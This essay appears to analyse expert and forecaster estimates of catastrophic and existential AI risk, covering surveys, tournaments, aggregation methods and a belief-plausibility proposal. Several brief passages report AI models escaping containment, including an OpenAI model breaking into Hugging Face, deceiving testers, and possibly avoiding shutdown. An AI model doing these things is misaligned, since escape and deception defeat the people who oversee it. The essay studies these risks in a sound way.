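Mitigations lowered the estimates most, in percentage points, for the risks that started highest. Saeri and colleagues point out that this may be partly arithmetic, since larger estimates have more room to fall. Proportional reductions partly avoid this problem. The estimate fell by about 44% for dangerous capabilities and 39% for power centralization, but by about 58% for competitive dynamics. The panel apparently thought races between developers were easier to mitigate than the other two risks. One expert argued that developers could form a jointly owned insurer and police each other through it. But Saeri and colleagues didn't ask which measures would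 work or what they would cost, so these reductions reflect general optimism more than the value of any policy.

In a separate question, every expert saw all 24 risks and chose up to three that concerned them most, which avoided the problem of different groups rating different risks. If everyone had chosen three at random, about 12.5% of experts would have chosen each risk.

| Top concern | Share of experts |
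|---|---|
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 26.8% |
| Power centralization | 23.5% |
| Disinformation and influence | 22.1% |
| Loss of consensus reality | 21.6% |
| Dangerous capabilities | 21.6% |

"Loss of consensus reality" refers to personalized misinformation that leaves people without shared facts. No risk came close to a majority. Overreliance on AI ranked 8th here but 20th by severity, perhaps because people outside the field know it from the news, or because the severity scale doesn't measure some of what bothers them about it.

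### What the averages hide

Competitive dynamics has the same mean severity as dangerous capabilities and as weapons and cyberattacks, despite its lower chance of catastrophe. The means match because specialists in competitive dynamics expected more harm just short of catastrophe, which makes the average of their points on levels 1 to 4 higher than for the other two risks. That average is 3.19, compared with 3.08 for dangerous capabilities.

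A full distribution tells readers more than its mean does, but it can also mislead. Imagine three panels:

- Panel A: every expert puts all 100 points on level 3.
- Panel B: half the experts put all their points on level 1, and the other half put all theirs on level 5.
- Panel C: every expert puts 50 points on level 1 and 50 on level 5.

All three panels have a mean of 3. Panel A gives catastrophe no chance, while panels B and C give it a 50% chance. The charts for B and C would look identical, even though the experts in panel B contradict each other and those in panel C all agree on 50%. Anyone acting on the result should want to know whether the experts disagree, because half of those in panel B are badly wrong and it may be possible to find out why.

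The confidence interval can separate these two cases. Any new sample from panel C would again give 50%, so its interval has no width. With 100 experts, the interval for panel B would run from about 40% to 60%. One can work backward from the published intervals in the same way to estimate the standard deviation, a measure of how far individual answers typically lie from the mean. With *n* raters, it is roughly

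SD ≈ √n × (width of the interval) ÷ 3.92.

For dangerous capabilities, an interval 9.5 points wide implies a standard deviation of about 27 percentage points, assuming all 120 specialists answered the question. That is larger than the mean of 21.5%. Since nobody can answer less than zero, most of them probably gave less than 21.5% and a minority gave much more. If three-quarters had said 7% and one-quarter 65%, the mean would be the same and the standard deviation almost as large. Saeri and colleagues say that the experts "diverge sharply" on the probability of catastrophe, but their headline figures are means, and medians would probably be much lower.

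The claim that every risk stays above 5% with mitigations needs more caution than the study's other claims. One of the 24 risks is AI welfare, the possible mistreatment of AI systems that can suffer, but none of the ten kinds of harm covers harm to AI systems. The team told the experts to adapt the human rights column for this risk, found that they struggled, and left the ratings out of its main charts. One expert thought it more than 99.999% likely that this risk amounted to nothing. The 5% floor may also partly result from the survey form, because 5 is the smallest number above zero for anyone who answers in multiples of five.

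### Deaths, dollars and democracy on one level

Level 5 begins at a million deaths or $100 billion, or $100,000 per death. Level 4 begins at about 100 deaths or $100 million, or $1 million per death. Relative to a death, a dollar therefore counts for ten times as much at Level 5 as at Level 4. Saeri and colleagues have a similar doubt about the political column, and suggest that permanent authoritarian rule might be closer in severity to 100 million deaths than to one million.

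The scale also describes financial losses at level 5 as "economic collapse", but the $100 billion figure for that level is only about a tenth of a percent of the world's yearly output. An expert who relied on the description would have rated catastrophe as much less likely than one who relied on the dollar figure.

The levels also leave a gap between $10 billion, where level 4 ends, and $100 billion, where level 5 begins, so a loss of $50 billion has no level. Level 5 originally began at $10 billion, but six experts who thought aloud while filling in a pilot version of the survey found this too low, and some risks were already causing more damage than that every year. The team raised the threshold to $100 billion but left level 4 as it was, because it judged that a sixth level would burden the experts without making their answers much more precise. One panelist later asked where to put a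 loss that fell in the gap. Anyone with such a loss in mind had to round it up or down, and rounding up increased their estimate of the chance of catastrophe.

It's also unclear whether the experts were rating single events or total damage. Two comments, one on cyberattacks and one on scams, put the catastrophic threshold at $20 billion per year. That figure isn't on the scale, but it equals $100 billion spread over five years. Whoever wrote these comments was apparently adding up all the damage over the period, and believed that both cyberattacks and AI scams had already passed the threshold. Another expert might have imagined a single enormous attack and judged it unlikely.

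The FBI recorded nearly $21 billion in losses from cyber-enabled crime in 2025, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026). Five years at that rate would come to about $105 billion. AI plays a part in only some of these crimes, but an expert who attributed losses to AI generously could call it a catastrophe if ordinary online crime merely continued. Disagreements about what to count may explain some of the wide spread in the answers, and the Delphi rounds evidently didn't resolve them.

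Some panelists asked what they should compare the harm with. One calculated that if a million software engineers earning $100,000 each lost their jobs to AI for a year, the loss would reach $100 billion, even if society as a whole were better off. Another asked whether to count all the harm from a biased system or only the harm beyond what people would have suffered without AI.

### Why the 18 figures don't combine

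With 18 risks at 10% or more, it is tempting to calculate the chance that at least one of them leads to catastrophe. If the risks were independent and each had a probability of exactly 10%, the answer would be

1 − 0.9¹⁸ ≈ 0.85, or 85%.

According to MIT Sloan's press release for the study, *International AI experts warn of potentially catastrophic risks from AI* (2026), the researchers think the figures should not be combined, because the categories overlap and the scenarios may interact.

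Suppose two companies are racing to release a model, regulators fail to intervene, the model is good at designing viruses, and a terrorist group uses it to start a pandemic. This one disaster belongs under competitive dynamics, governance failure, dangerous capabilities, and weapons and cyberattacks. If it has a 10% chance and is the only catastrophe anyone expects, all four rows will show 10%, but the chance of at least one catastrophe is still 10%. Treating the rows as independent would give 34%. Competitive dynamics is especially prone to this double counting. Peter Slattery, one of the study's core researchers, described it as "an instrumental risk that creates other risks" in an interview for Burnham's *These are the most urgent AI risks, according to 272 experts*.

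Without knowing how the risks overlap, one can only say that the chance of at least one catastrophe is no lower than the largest single figure, 21.5%. The sum of the figures would be the upper limit, but it exceeds 100%, so it doesn't narrow the range. Even the lower limit requires treating the answers of 24 different groups as one person's beliefs. The team would have had to ask for an overall figure to get one, but it didn't ask.

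### Comparison with forecasters

Saeri and colleagues write that their results agree with forecasting platforms to "within an order of magnitude". That is a loose standard, since anything from about 2% to 100% is within a factor of ten of 20%. As evidence, they cite one question on the public forecasting site Metaculus, *Before 2032, will we see an event precipitated by AI malfunction*, which covers events that cause at least 1,000 deaths or $200 billion in damage. The community's estimate was 25% in a copy of the page showing 37 forecasters. It had risen to 40% by around October 2025, according to a list of related forecasts beside another Metaculus question, dschwarz and will_aldred's *Will an infrastructure disaster costing >$1B in a G20 country* (2023).

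The Metaculus question has a death threshold a thousand times lower than the Delphi study's, which makes a "yes" more likely. But *Probability of AI caused disaster* explains that the AI has to malfunction, which makes a "yes" less likely because disasters that someone causes deliberately with AI don't count. The same post shows that the threshold matters a lot, since a similar question that required only 100 deaths or $1 billion in damage stood at 80% when the stricter one stood at 25%.

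In a footnote, Saeri and colleagues mention tournaments in which forecasters gave far lower figures, from 0.01% to 0.35% by 2030. Even the highest is about 60 times smaller than 21.5%. They attribute the difference to the tournaments' stricter definitions, such as 800 million deaths instead of one million. This is a fair point, and the stricter definition also excludes catastrophes that are only financial or political. But nobody knows how much of the gap it explains, because the Delphi panel gave no separate estimate for deaths.

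The Forecasting Research Institute's survey from May and June 2026 allows a closer comparison. Respondents estimated the chance of an AI-driven event that causes at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage. The median expert gave this a 62% chance by 2050 and, if it did happen, a 25% chance that it would happen by 2031. Multiplying the two gives roughly 16% by 2031, and the median superforecaster's answers give about 18%.

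| Source | What counts | Deadline | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Saeri and colleagues | A million deaths, $100 billion or comparable harm, from dangerous capabilities alone | Late 2030 | 21.5% (mean) |
| Metaculus | AI malfunction with 1,000 deaths or $200 billion in damage | Before 2032 | 25%, later 40% |
| Forecasting Research Institute | Any AI-driven event with 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage | 2031 | About 16% (from experts' medians) |
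| Tournaments cited by Saeri and colleagues | Stricter, such as 800 million deaths | 2030 | 0.01% to 0.35% |

The Delphi panel thus gave a single category of risk a higher chance of catastrophe than the institute's experts gave to any AI event, even one with 50 deaths. Part of the gap comes from comparing a mean with medians, and part from the Delphi scale, which counts political harm and possibly accumulated losses. The panel may also have been more pessimistic. The two sets of estimates don't seem to agree, though they don't clearly contradict each other.

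### Reception

News reports dropped many of these qualifications. Axios' *These 5 AI risks have the highest potential for catastrophe* (2026) opened with a one-in-five chance of dangerous weapons capabilities or mass harm "that could kill millions", and mentioned the financial and political thresholds only further down. It also said the chances remained above 10% with mitigations, which is true of only three of the five risks it listed. CFO Dive gave a single figure of 10% for "rogue or weaponized" AI, although the panel's estimates for dangerous capabilities and for weapons were both about twice that. IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn* (2026) wrote of a very real risk of "an international catastrophe", which treats many overlapping categories as one event.

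The project's own websites sometimes described the results in misleading terms. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence* states that 18 risks "carry" at least a 10% probability of catastrophe, which makes the experts' estimates sound like measurements. A guide to the project's charts, the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Severity & Concern*, describes the bars as the percentage of experts who "chose Catastrophic", but experts could spread points across severity levels instead of choosing one. If 21.5% of the 120 experts had chosen "catastrophic", about 26 would have expected catastrophe and 94 would not. With spread points, all 120 could have considered catastrophe possible but unlikely.

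Neil Thompson, another of the core researchers, said in the press release that people would treat risks of this size as intolerable in nuclear power or aviation. The comparison is reasonable for the chance of a million deaths. But the panel's figures also cover large financial losses, and they are averages of opinion, whereas nuclear engineers calculate risk from the failure rates of parts such as pumps and valves. A regulator could still decide that a 10% estimate from specialists justifies stronger rules, but that would be a judgment about how to act under ignorance, which existing safety limits don't determine.

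In a comment on Slattery's *[New Paper] Prioritizing Risks from AI* (2026), Vasco Grilo wondered how much the probabilities would change if the questions covered all sources of risk, not just AI. If they would hardly change, AI may not have made the world more dangerous, and experts may merely associate it with every danger because companies and governments are building it into nearly everything. The panelists had also asked what to compare the harm with, but Grilo applied that question to the whole study.

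Grilo's objection is strong for cybercrime, inequality and environmental damage, which would all continue without AI, but weaker for misaligned AI, which can't exist without AI. Researchers could test it by asking for the risk from any cause as well as the risk from AI, as the Forecasting Research Institute did for disasters that kill more than 10% of humanity. Assuming rapid AI progress, the median expert put the chance of such a disaster by 2100 at 15% from any cause and 10% from AI. This comparison doesn't fully answer the objection, because some of the disasters that experts attribute to AI might have happened anyway.

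### The case for a ranking

Saeri and colleagues concede many of the objections to their numbers. They acknowledge that skilled forecasters might be better calibrated, but chose specialists because they thought generalists wouldn't know enough to tell 24 technical risks apart. They present the results as a guide to priorities. Slattery told Burnham that the study identifies what experts think is "worth paying attention to now", not what will definitely happen.

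Governments and companies have to divide their attention among risks, and without a survey like this they would probably follow the news or experts they happened to know. A ranking is also less sensitive to some errors than the probabilities themselves. If all the experts doubled their estimates out of alarm, the order would stay the same. Errors that affect some risks more than others could still change the order, for example if specialists in one field were more pessimistic or if financial losses reached level 5 on the scale too easily.

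The most trustworthy results are therefore the ones that hold up on several measures. Only dangerous capabilities, weapons and cyberattacks, and power centralization are in the top five by mean severity, in the top five concerns of the whole panel, and above 10% with mitigations. The order of these three risks means little, but there is a decent case for examining them before, say, false information.

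The team has also published its data, so others can calculate medians, measure how much the experts disagreed, or leave out groups of raters. It suggests repeating the survey to see how opinions change as AI improves. A second round would be useful soon because the experts last answered in November 2025. In July 2026, as Axios noted, an OpenAI model escaped its containment and broke into the AI platform Hugging Face, and specialists in dangerous capabilities might now answer differently.

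## Extinction forecasts that differ by a factor of 250

The Delphi panel looked only as far as 2030, but other studies have asked how likely AI is, by 2100, to cause human extinction or a collapse from which humanity never recovers. When researchers put this question to 22 people in 2023, the 11 who were worried about AI gave a median answer of 25%, which is 250 times the 11 skeptics' median of 0.10%. The researchers had deliberately recruited people who disagreed, so the ratio doesn't measure how far apart experts are in general. But the two groups hardly changed their estimates over eight weeks of debate.

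### The 2022 tournament

The 2023 study followed up the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran from June to October 2022. The tournament's 169 participants were 89 superforecasters and 80 experts on AI, nuclear weapons, biology or existential risk in general. (Rose Hadshar, who wrote up the AI results with the institute, gives 80 superforecasters and 89 experts, but also reports that 88 superforecasters answered the AI questions.) Over four stages, participants made forecasts, discussed them in teams, wrote down their reasons and revised their forecasts.

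Because forecasters in 2022 couldn't wait until 2100 to be rewarded for accuracy, the institute used reciprocal scoring for questions beyond 2030. Participants gave their own forecasts and also predicted what the other superforecasters and experts would say. Those who predicted the others' forecasts best scored highest. The hope is that people trying to predict the answers of a careful group will find it easiest to work out the most defensible answer. Participants could also win prizes for well-argued written reasons.

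The tournament asked about two outcomes. In a catastrophe, AI would kill more than 10% of humanity within five years. In an extinction, it would leave fewer than 5,000 people alive. The median forecasts were:

| Outcome | Group | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe | AI experts (30) | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |
| Catastrophe | Superforecasters (88) | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
| Extinction | AI experts (29) | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% |
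| Extinction | Superforecasters (88) | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |

Saeri and colleagues cite the tournament for "roughly a 3% chance" of extinction from AI this century. That figure is the median of 29 AI experts, and the much larger group of superforecasters gave about an eighth of it. For extinction by 2030, the experts' figure is 200 times the superforecasters'.

The AI experts also disagreed among themselves. The middle half of their estimates ran from 0.25% to 12%, as the computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) note in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*. At least a quarter of the experts therefore gave a lower estimate than the typical superforecaster.

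Neither group was a random sample. Commenters on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* (2023) noted that, according to the full report, 42% of the experts had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. Many people in the effective altruism movement work on existential risk. About half of the experts dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters. One commenter suspected that experts willing to spend months on such a project were unusually open to strange ideas, which could have raised their estimates.

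Participants who were best at predicting other people's answers gave lower estimates of risk. The median estimate for extinction by 2100 was 0.088% among the top fifth of superforecasters and 0.24% among the top fifth of AI experts. Their skill at predicting answers may not make these figures more reliable. Hadshar warns that superforecasters scored well mainly because they could predict other superforecasters, a small community whose members have often discussed forecasts with each other. The top fifth of AI experts was only five people.

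A survey after the tournament tested whether the groups disagreed mostly about how soon advanced AI would arrive. It asked them to assume that artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can cheaply replace human labor, would exist by 2070. Among those who responded, the superforecasters' median for extinction by 2100 rose from 0.225% to 1%, and the AI experts' from 2% to 6%. The ratio between the groups fell only from about nine to six, so most of the disagreement was about what AGI would do once it existed. (The comparison is a little rough, because the later question didn't specify AI as the cause of extinction.)

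### Eight weeks of argument

*Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025), the tournament's peer-reviewed write-up, reports that neither side materially changed the other's views in four months of discussion. Some readers blamed the discussion for this. The blogger Scott Alexander, who had put the chance of extinction from AI at 33%, wrote in *The Extinction Tournament* (Astral Codex Ten, 2023) that many participants hadn't really encountered the arguments before.

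Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues tested this explanation in April and May 2023 and reported the results in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (2024). Their skeptics were nine superforecasters and two experts who had put the probability of extinction from AI below 1% in the tournament. The concerned participants were AI safety researchers and generalist researchers whom the organizers expected to give estimates above 10%. Open Philanthropy, a foundation that funds work on AI risk, paid for the study, and its staff recommended some of the concerned participants.

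The median skeptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant 31. They debated in an online forum, and every two weeks each skeptic had a call with someone from the other side in which they summarized each other's views. Their estimates of existential catastrophe by 2100 changed as follows:

| Group | Median at start | Median at end | Mean at end | Range at end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
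| Concerned | 25% | 20% | 23.8% | 2.4% to 55% |
| Skeptics | 0.10% | 0.12% | 0.46% | 0.0001% to 2% |

The ratio of the medians fell only from 250 to about 167, and partly because of outside events. OpenAI had just released GPT-4, and governments and the public were starting to pay attention to AI risk. Six of the concerned participants lowered their estimates, and three of them cited the policy response. One of the three went from 60% to 30%.

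The two groups seem to have understood each other's arguments. At the end of the project, participants listed the best arguments on each side, and the lists largely matched. Both groups listed the skeptics' arguments that extinction would require many things to go wrong, that killing everyone is hard, and that theoretical arguments deserve little weight without real examples. Both also listed the concerned group's points about fast progress, strong incentives to cut corners, and the lack of any known way to make powerful AI reliably share human goals. Rosenberg and colleagues count this as moderate evidence against the idea that the groups simply hadn't understood each other. The evidence can't be stronger than that because people can summarize an argument correctly without seriously considering that it might be true.

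### Questions that would change their minds

The participants also looked for "cruxes", questions that would mostly be resolved by 2030 and whose answers would change their estimates for 2100. They and the organizers came up with about 250 candidates. METR is an organization that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, and the best shared crux was whether it or a similar group would conclude by the end of 2030 that leading models can copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid being shut down outside the laboratory.

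Rosenberg and colleagues worked through this question for one typical pair, a skeptic they call Blake (0.2%) and a concerned participant they call Yael (22.9%).

| Evaluators' conclusion | Blake's estimate | Yael's estimate | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models have these abilities | 0.22% | 30.5% | 30.3 points |
| No such conclusion by 2030 | 0.196% | 19.4% | 19.2 points |

Blake gave the alarming conclusion a 15% chance and Yael gave it 31.5%, which the researchers combined into 22.2%. The expected gap after 2030 is then

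0.222 × 30.3 + 0.778 × 19.2 ≈ 21.7 points,

about one point less than today's 22.7. (Rosenberg and colleagues measure disagreement on a logarithmic scale and report a reduction of about 5%.) The alarming answer would actually push the pair further apart. The gap shrinks on average because Yael would relax somewhat if the years passed without such a finding.

Arithmetic also limits how much a skeptic can expect their estimate to change. Someone who puts the probability of a catastrophe at 0.1% can't consistently believe they have more than a 10% chance of soon raising that estimate to 1%, because 10% × 1% is already 0.1%.

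Of the questions that would be answered by 2030, the most informative for each group was whether people it trusted would change their minds. If at least three of five named AI safety researchers halved their estimates, the median concerned participant's estimate would drop from 25% to 6%, but the median skeptic's wouldn't change. The median skeptic's estimate would rise to 1% if the typical superforecaster came to put the chance of extinction at 5% or more. Some much-discussed questions, including whether the US economy would grow by 4% a year and whether the government would require safety testing, made no difference to the median member of either group.

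Participants also disagreed about whether some events would raise or lower the risk of catastrophe. When asked about a year before 2070 in which the world economy grew by more than 15%, ten of the 22 said it would raise the risk, eight said it would lower it, and four saw no effect. Such growth would mean that AI had become very powerful, but perhaps also that people had learned to control it.

### Where the gap comes from

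Both groups expected AI to outperform humans at nearly all economically relevant thinking by 2100, with median probabilities of 90% for the skeptics and 88% for the concerned. They differed over how quickly that would give AI power over the world. The median concerned participant expected AI to displace humans as the main force shaping the future by 2045, and the median skeptic by 2450. The skeptics thought that some important tasks would still need people, that robots would lag behind software, and that companies would be slow to adopt what engineers built.

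The disagreement shrinks when the question covers a longer period and more outcomes. Rosenberg and colleagues asked about a group of bad outcomes from AI that included extinction, the loss of half the population, and a collapse in human well-being.

| Period | Concerned (median) | Skeptics (median) |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2100 | 35% | 7.6% |
| 2100 to 2200 | 3% | 12% |
| 2200 to 3023 | 1% | 20% |
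| Whole period | 40% | 30% |

The skeptics' medians for the three periods add up to 39.6% instead of 30% because medians, unlike means, don't have to add up. Over a thousand years the ratio is 1.3. The gap by 2100 also narrows when the outcome is broader, with medians of 32% and 1% for AI killing more than 60% of humanity. Many of the skeptics were therefore more worried about AI than 0.12% suggests, but they thought that people in remote places would survive and that the worst dangers would come later.

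That still leaves a 32-fold difference, which Rosenberg and colleagues attribute partly to different general views of how the world works. The skeptics started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly, while the concerned group started from what happened to large mammals on most continents after humans, a more intelligent species, arrived. Both are reasonable appeals to history, and nothing the participants learned in eight weeks could show which comparison was right.

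### What has happened since

Some of the tournament's short-term questions now have answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* (2025) scored 38 of the 172 questions. Both groups had underestimated AI, as the probabilities they gave to what actually happened show:

| What AI achieved | Domain experts | Superforecasters |
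|---|---|---|
| Its score on MATH, a set of competition problems | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Its score on MMLU, exam questions in many subjects | 25% | 7.2% |
| Its score on QuALITY, a reading test with long texts | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

The superforecasters had expected an AI to win Olympiad gold in 2035 and the experts in 2030. The experts were closer on this question, but the two groups were about equally accurate over all 38 questions. Both overestimated green technology, for example. The typical individual in either group did no better than a simple rule that predicts no change.

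The institute found almost no correlation between accuracy on these questions and beliefs about existential risk. The AI results still count against one of the skeptics' premises, that powerful AI will take a long time to build. But there is a limit to how much this should change the superforecasters' estimates, because when they assumed AGI by 2070, they went up to 1%, not to 3% or 25%.

The institute's 2026 survey doesn't suggest that experts have become much more alarmed after four years of startling AI progress. Its median forecast was a 10% chance of an AI disaster killing more than 10% of humanity by 2100, assuming rapid AI progress. The AI experts in 2022 gave 12% without that assumption. The panels were different, so the small drop means little.

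The METR question stays open until the end of 2030. The OpenAI model that broke into Hugging Face showed something close to one of the three abilities. A positive answer would also require evaluators to conclude that models can acquire resources and copy themselves.

### Percentages and odds

The way researchers ask for a probability can affect the answer more than their choice of respondents does. Alongside the tournament, the institute surveyed members of the public about extinction. Some answered in percentages and others in odds, such as "1 in 1,000". According to a comment on the institute's announcement, the odds format produced estimates about six orders of magnitude lower, a much larger difference than the factor of 250 between forecasts. A reduction of that size would turn 3% into about 1 in 33 million.

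One explanation is that a percentage scale draws people toward the numbers between 1 and 99, while odds remind them of lotteries. Another commenter suspected that the examples given with the odds question, many of which were very unlikely events, influenced the answers. To distinguish between these explanations, this commenter proposed giving one group low-probability examples in percentages (a 0.0003% lifetime chance of dying from lightning) and another group examples in odds that include common events (a 1 in 6 chance of rolling a particular number on a die).

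An employee of the institute replied that the size of the effect had surprised the team, but tournament participants were probably less susceptible because experts mostly had views already and superforecasters are used to working with probabilities. This is plausible, but as the first commenter noted, the effect could be a thousand times weaker for superforecasters and still change their answers by a factor of 1,000. An easy precaution would be to ask for every extinction estimate in both formats and have people explain any mismatch.

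The follow-up study also allows an unplanned comparison of quick and slow forecasts, because participants answered some questions twice, first in ten minutes and later in about an hour. The concerned group's median for the METR finding fell from 40% in the quick answers to 25% in the slow ones. The median skeptic's quick answer was that such a finding would raise their estimate of the risk of catastrophe to 0.25%, compared with 1% in the slow answer.

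Another pair of questions concerned AI killing people in two separate events, the second worse than the first. This would have raised the concerned group's median to 37% in the quick version but lowered it to 17% in the slow one, perhaps because participants had time to consider how governments would react. The wording may have differed slightly between versions, and the group had only eleven people, but they were specialists, and their answers changed by large factors within weeks.

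### Combining forecasts that disagree

Anyone who wants one number from a divided panel has to choose an aggregation rule. Suppose three forecasters give AI-caused extinction 0.1%, 1% and 25%. The mean is 8.7% and the median is 1%. A third option is the geometric mean of odds, which first turns each probability *p* into odds, *p*/(1 − *p*):

0.1% → 0.001001, 1% → 0.010101, 25% → 0.333333.

The cube root of their product is about 0.0150. Turning this back into a probability gives 0.0150/1.0150, or about 1.5%.

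The three rules are sensitive to different forecasts. If the most worried forecaster goes from 25% to 50%, the mean nearly doubles to 17%, the geometric mean of odds rises to 2.1%, and the median stays at 1%. If the least worried forecaster goes from 0.1% to 0.0001%, the mean hardly changes, but the geometric mean of odds falls by a factor of ten, to 0.15%. This sensitivity is a serious weakness of the geometric mean of odds when people give tiny probabilities, because the forecaster may have had no strong reason for choosing 0.0001% over 0.1%.

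In the follow-up study, the two groups were the same size, so the mean of all 22 final forecasts is halfway between the group means of 0.46% and 23.8%, or about 12%. The median is 2.2%, halfway between the highest skeptic's final forecast of 2% and the lowest concerned participant's 2.4%. The median would have been quite different if the organizers had invited five more people from either side.

The mean makes sense for someone who thinks that one of the forecasters is right but has no idea which. The median protects against a few extreme answers, and in the tournament's short-term questions it was about one standard deviation more accurate than individual forecasters. That is decent evidence for using medians on questions about next year's benchmarks. It's much weaker evidence for questions about 2100, where errors may not cancel out because everyone could share the same mistaken assumption.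 For readers of the follow-up study, two separate medians are more useful than any combined figure. (Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology argues in CSET's *Beyond Pdoom for AI Risk* (2026) that ignorance dominates here and that probability may not be the best way to express it.)

### Should governments use these numbers?

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that governments shouldn't base policy on extinction forecasts. They don't object to such forecasts as research or as a guide for private decisions. But they think a government that restricts people's freedom must justify this to them, and that a forecaster could justify a probability in only three ways.

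One way to estimate a probability is to count similar events, as car insurers do. Extinction from AI has no suitable reference class. People have tried animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and deadly accidents, but none of these provides much evidence about whether anyone will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it.

A second method is to calculate the probability from an accepted theory. Astronomers can do this for asteroids because they have observed thousands of small impacts and know how the frequency of impacts falls with size. There is no comparable model of technological progress and politics.

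Only the forecaster's judgment is left, and Narayanan and Kapoor call such estimates "feelings dressed up as numbers". A track record can be a reason to trust a forecaster's judgment, but a good record on elections is weak evidence of good judgment about AI. They also doubt that scores can identify a forecaster who exaggerates rare risks. In their thought experiment, two forecasters know every true probability, but one of them never gives an estimate below 1%. With a common scoring rule, it would take around a hundred million forecasts to be 95% sure that the more accurate forecaster gets the better score.

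This calculation is a weaker objection than it appears, because it has the two forecasters answer different questions, and chance differences between the questions hide the small difference in skill. A test on rare events alone would be much quicker. Someone who gives 1% to each of 1,000 unrelated events should see about ten of them happen. If the true probabilities are one in a million, almost certainly none will, whereas if the 1% forecasts were right, the chance of seeing none would be 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 0.004%. Such a test could therefore detect exaggeration of rare risks in principle. In practice, nobody has 1,000 events resembling an AI catastrophe, which is the problem Narayanan and Kapoor start with.

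They also suspect that the estimates are too high, because people who believe AI will transform the world are more likely to become AI researchers, and people worried about extinction are more likely to take up forecasting. Both biases are plausible, but others would push the estimates down. The tournament's superforecasters underestimated AI progress more than anyone else the institute compared them with in its AI results, and people who dismiss the risk of extinction may not study it closely enough to find out whether they're wrong.

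Some of the tournament's organizers had conceded in advance that forecasting tournaments are poorly suited to the subject. *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, 2022) cites slow feedback on accuracy and the difficulty of finding good short-term indicators.

The main reply to Narayanan and Kapoor is that governments can't avoid making an estimate. Suppose a measure costs *C* and would remove a fraction *r* of the risk of a loss *L*. On expected loss alone, it is worth taking if the probability of the loss exceeds

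p = C ÷ (r × L).

If a measure would remove a tenth of the risk of extinction, and each of 8 billion lives is valued at $1 million, then a measure costing $1 billion is worthwhile when the probability of extinction is above about 1 in 800,000, far below even the median skeptic's 0.12%. If it costs $10 trillion, as a long halt to AI development might, the threshold is 1.25%, between the superforecasters' 0.38% and the AI experts' 3%. An official who rejects the $1 billion measure because the risk is "speculative" is acting as if the probability were below 1 in 800,000, or as if the measure wouldn't work. Unless the official gives a number, nobody can tell which of these the official believes, or argue with it. Narayanan and Kapoor make this kind of judgment about probability themselves when they remark that governments don't worry much about alien invasions.

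Ezra Karger, the institute's research director, gave a related reason in the 80,000 Hours interview *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*. He said people find it much harder to discuss where they disagree about policy without a reference set of probabilities. The tournament's results partly support him. Despite their different forecasts, both groups gave AI the largest share when asked how to divide an extra $10,000, or the time of 100 new researchers, among existential risks. One skeptic in the follow-up study thought that a 1% chance of losing 60% of humanity called for the same policy response as a 25% chance. The exact figure may therefore matter little when deciding on cheap measures.

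Narayanan and Kapoor could exploit a weakness in the threshold calculation. The assumption that the measure cuts the risk by a tenth is as much a guess as the probability, and with a loss this large, almost any invented danger will pass the threshold. A person who gives alien invasion a 1 in 100,000 chance could use the same formula to demand a billion dollars for planetary defense. The AI estimate, unlike the alien one, has evidence behind it, such as models that already deceive their testers or break out of test environments. An official who wants to restrict AI companies will have to defend that evidence in public.

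## A proposal to report belief and plausibility beside probability

A forecaster who gives an AI catastrophe a 25% chance may have plenty of evidence or almost none. Andrew Lohn (2026), a senior fellow at Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, proposed a way to tell these cases apart in *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, a brief for policymakers. He wants policymakers to keep asking experts for a probability, but also to ask how strong the evidence is that the catastrophe will happen and how strong the evidence is that it won't.

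The mathematics comes from Dempster-Shafer theory, which the statisticians Arthur Dempster and Glenn Shafer developed in the 1960s and 1970s.

### A die with three hidden sides

Lohn's main example is a six-sided die. Someone has seen three sides, one with a star and two blank, and doesn't know what is on the other three. Three questions about the next roll have different answers:

- How much evidence is there for a star? One side in six certainly has one, so the belief in a star is 1/6, or about 17%.
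- How much room does the evidence leave for a star? Two sides are blank and any of the other four could have a star, so the plausibility is 4/6, or about 67%.
- How likely is a star? One of the three visible sides has one, so a reasonable estimate of the probability is 1/3, or about 33%.

A subjective probability is often called a degree of belief, but Lohn uses "belief" for only the part that evidence supports, so a belief of 17% in a star doesn't imply a belief of 83% in a blank.

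Lohn writes an expert's position as a triplet [C, N, I]: certainty that the catastrophe will happen, certainty that it won't, and ignorance. The three numbers add up to one. Belief is C, and plausibility is C + I, or equivalently 1 − N. The triplet for the die is [1/6, 2/6, 3/6].

A courtroom example shows why ignorance needs a separate number. Mrs. Peacock, a witness who is 80% reliable, accuses Colonel Mustard of murder. Her testimony gives the jury 80% belief in his guilt but no belief in his innocence, because an unreliable witness may still name the right person. The remaining 20% is ignorance, so the triplet is [0.8, 0, 0.2].

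Lohn argues that AI risk involves much more ignorance than chance. He mentions a study in which AI models advocated using tactical nuclear weapons in 95% of simulations. The 95% figure is a measured frequency, but experts still don't know how a real crisis would develop or how far leaders would defer to an AI's advice.

### Different triplets with the same probability

Lohn calculates the probability from the first two numbers alone:

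p = C ÷ (C + N)

Both [0.25, 0.75, 0] and [0.001, 0.003, 0.996] therefore give a probability of 25%. An expert with the first triplet has no ignorance and thinks the evidence weighs three to one against catastrophe, so the plausibility of catastrophe is also 25%. An expert with the second has almost no evidence either way, so the plausibility is 99.7%. More research might completely change the second expert's estimate, which is useful to know before funding that research.

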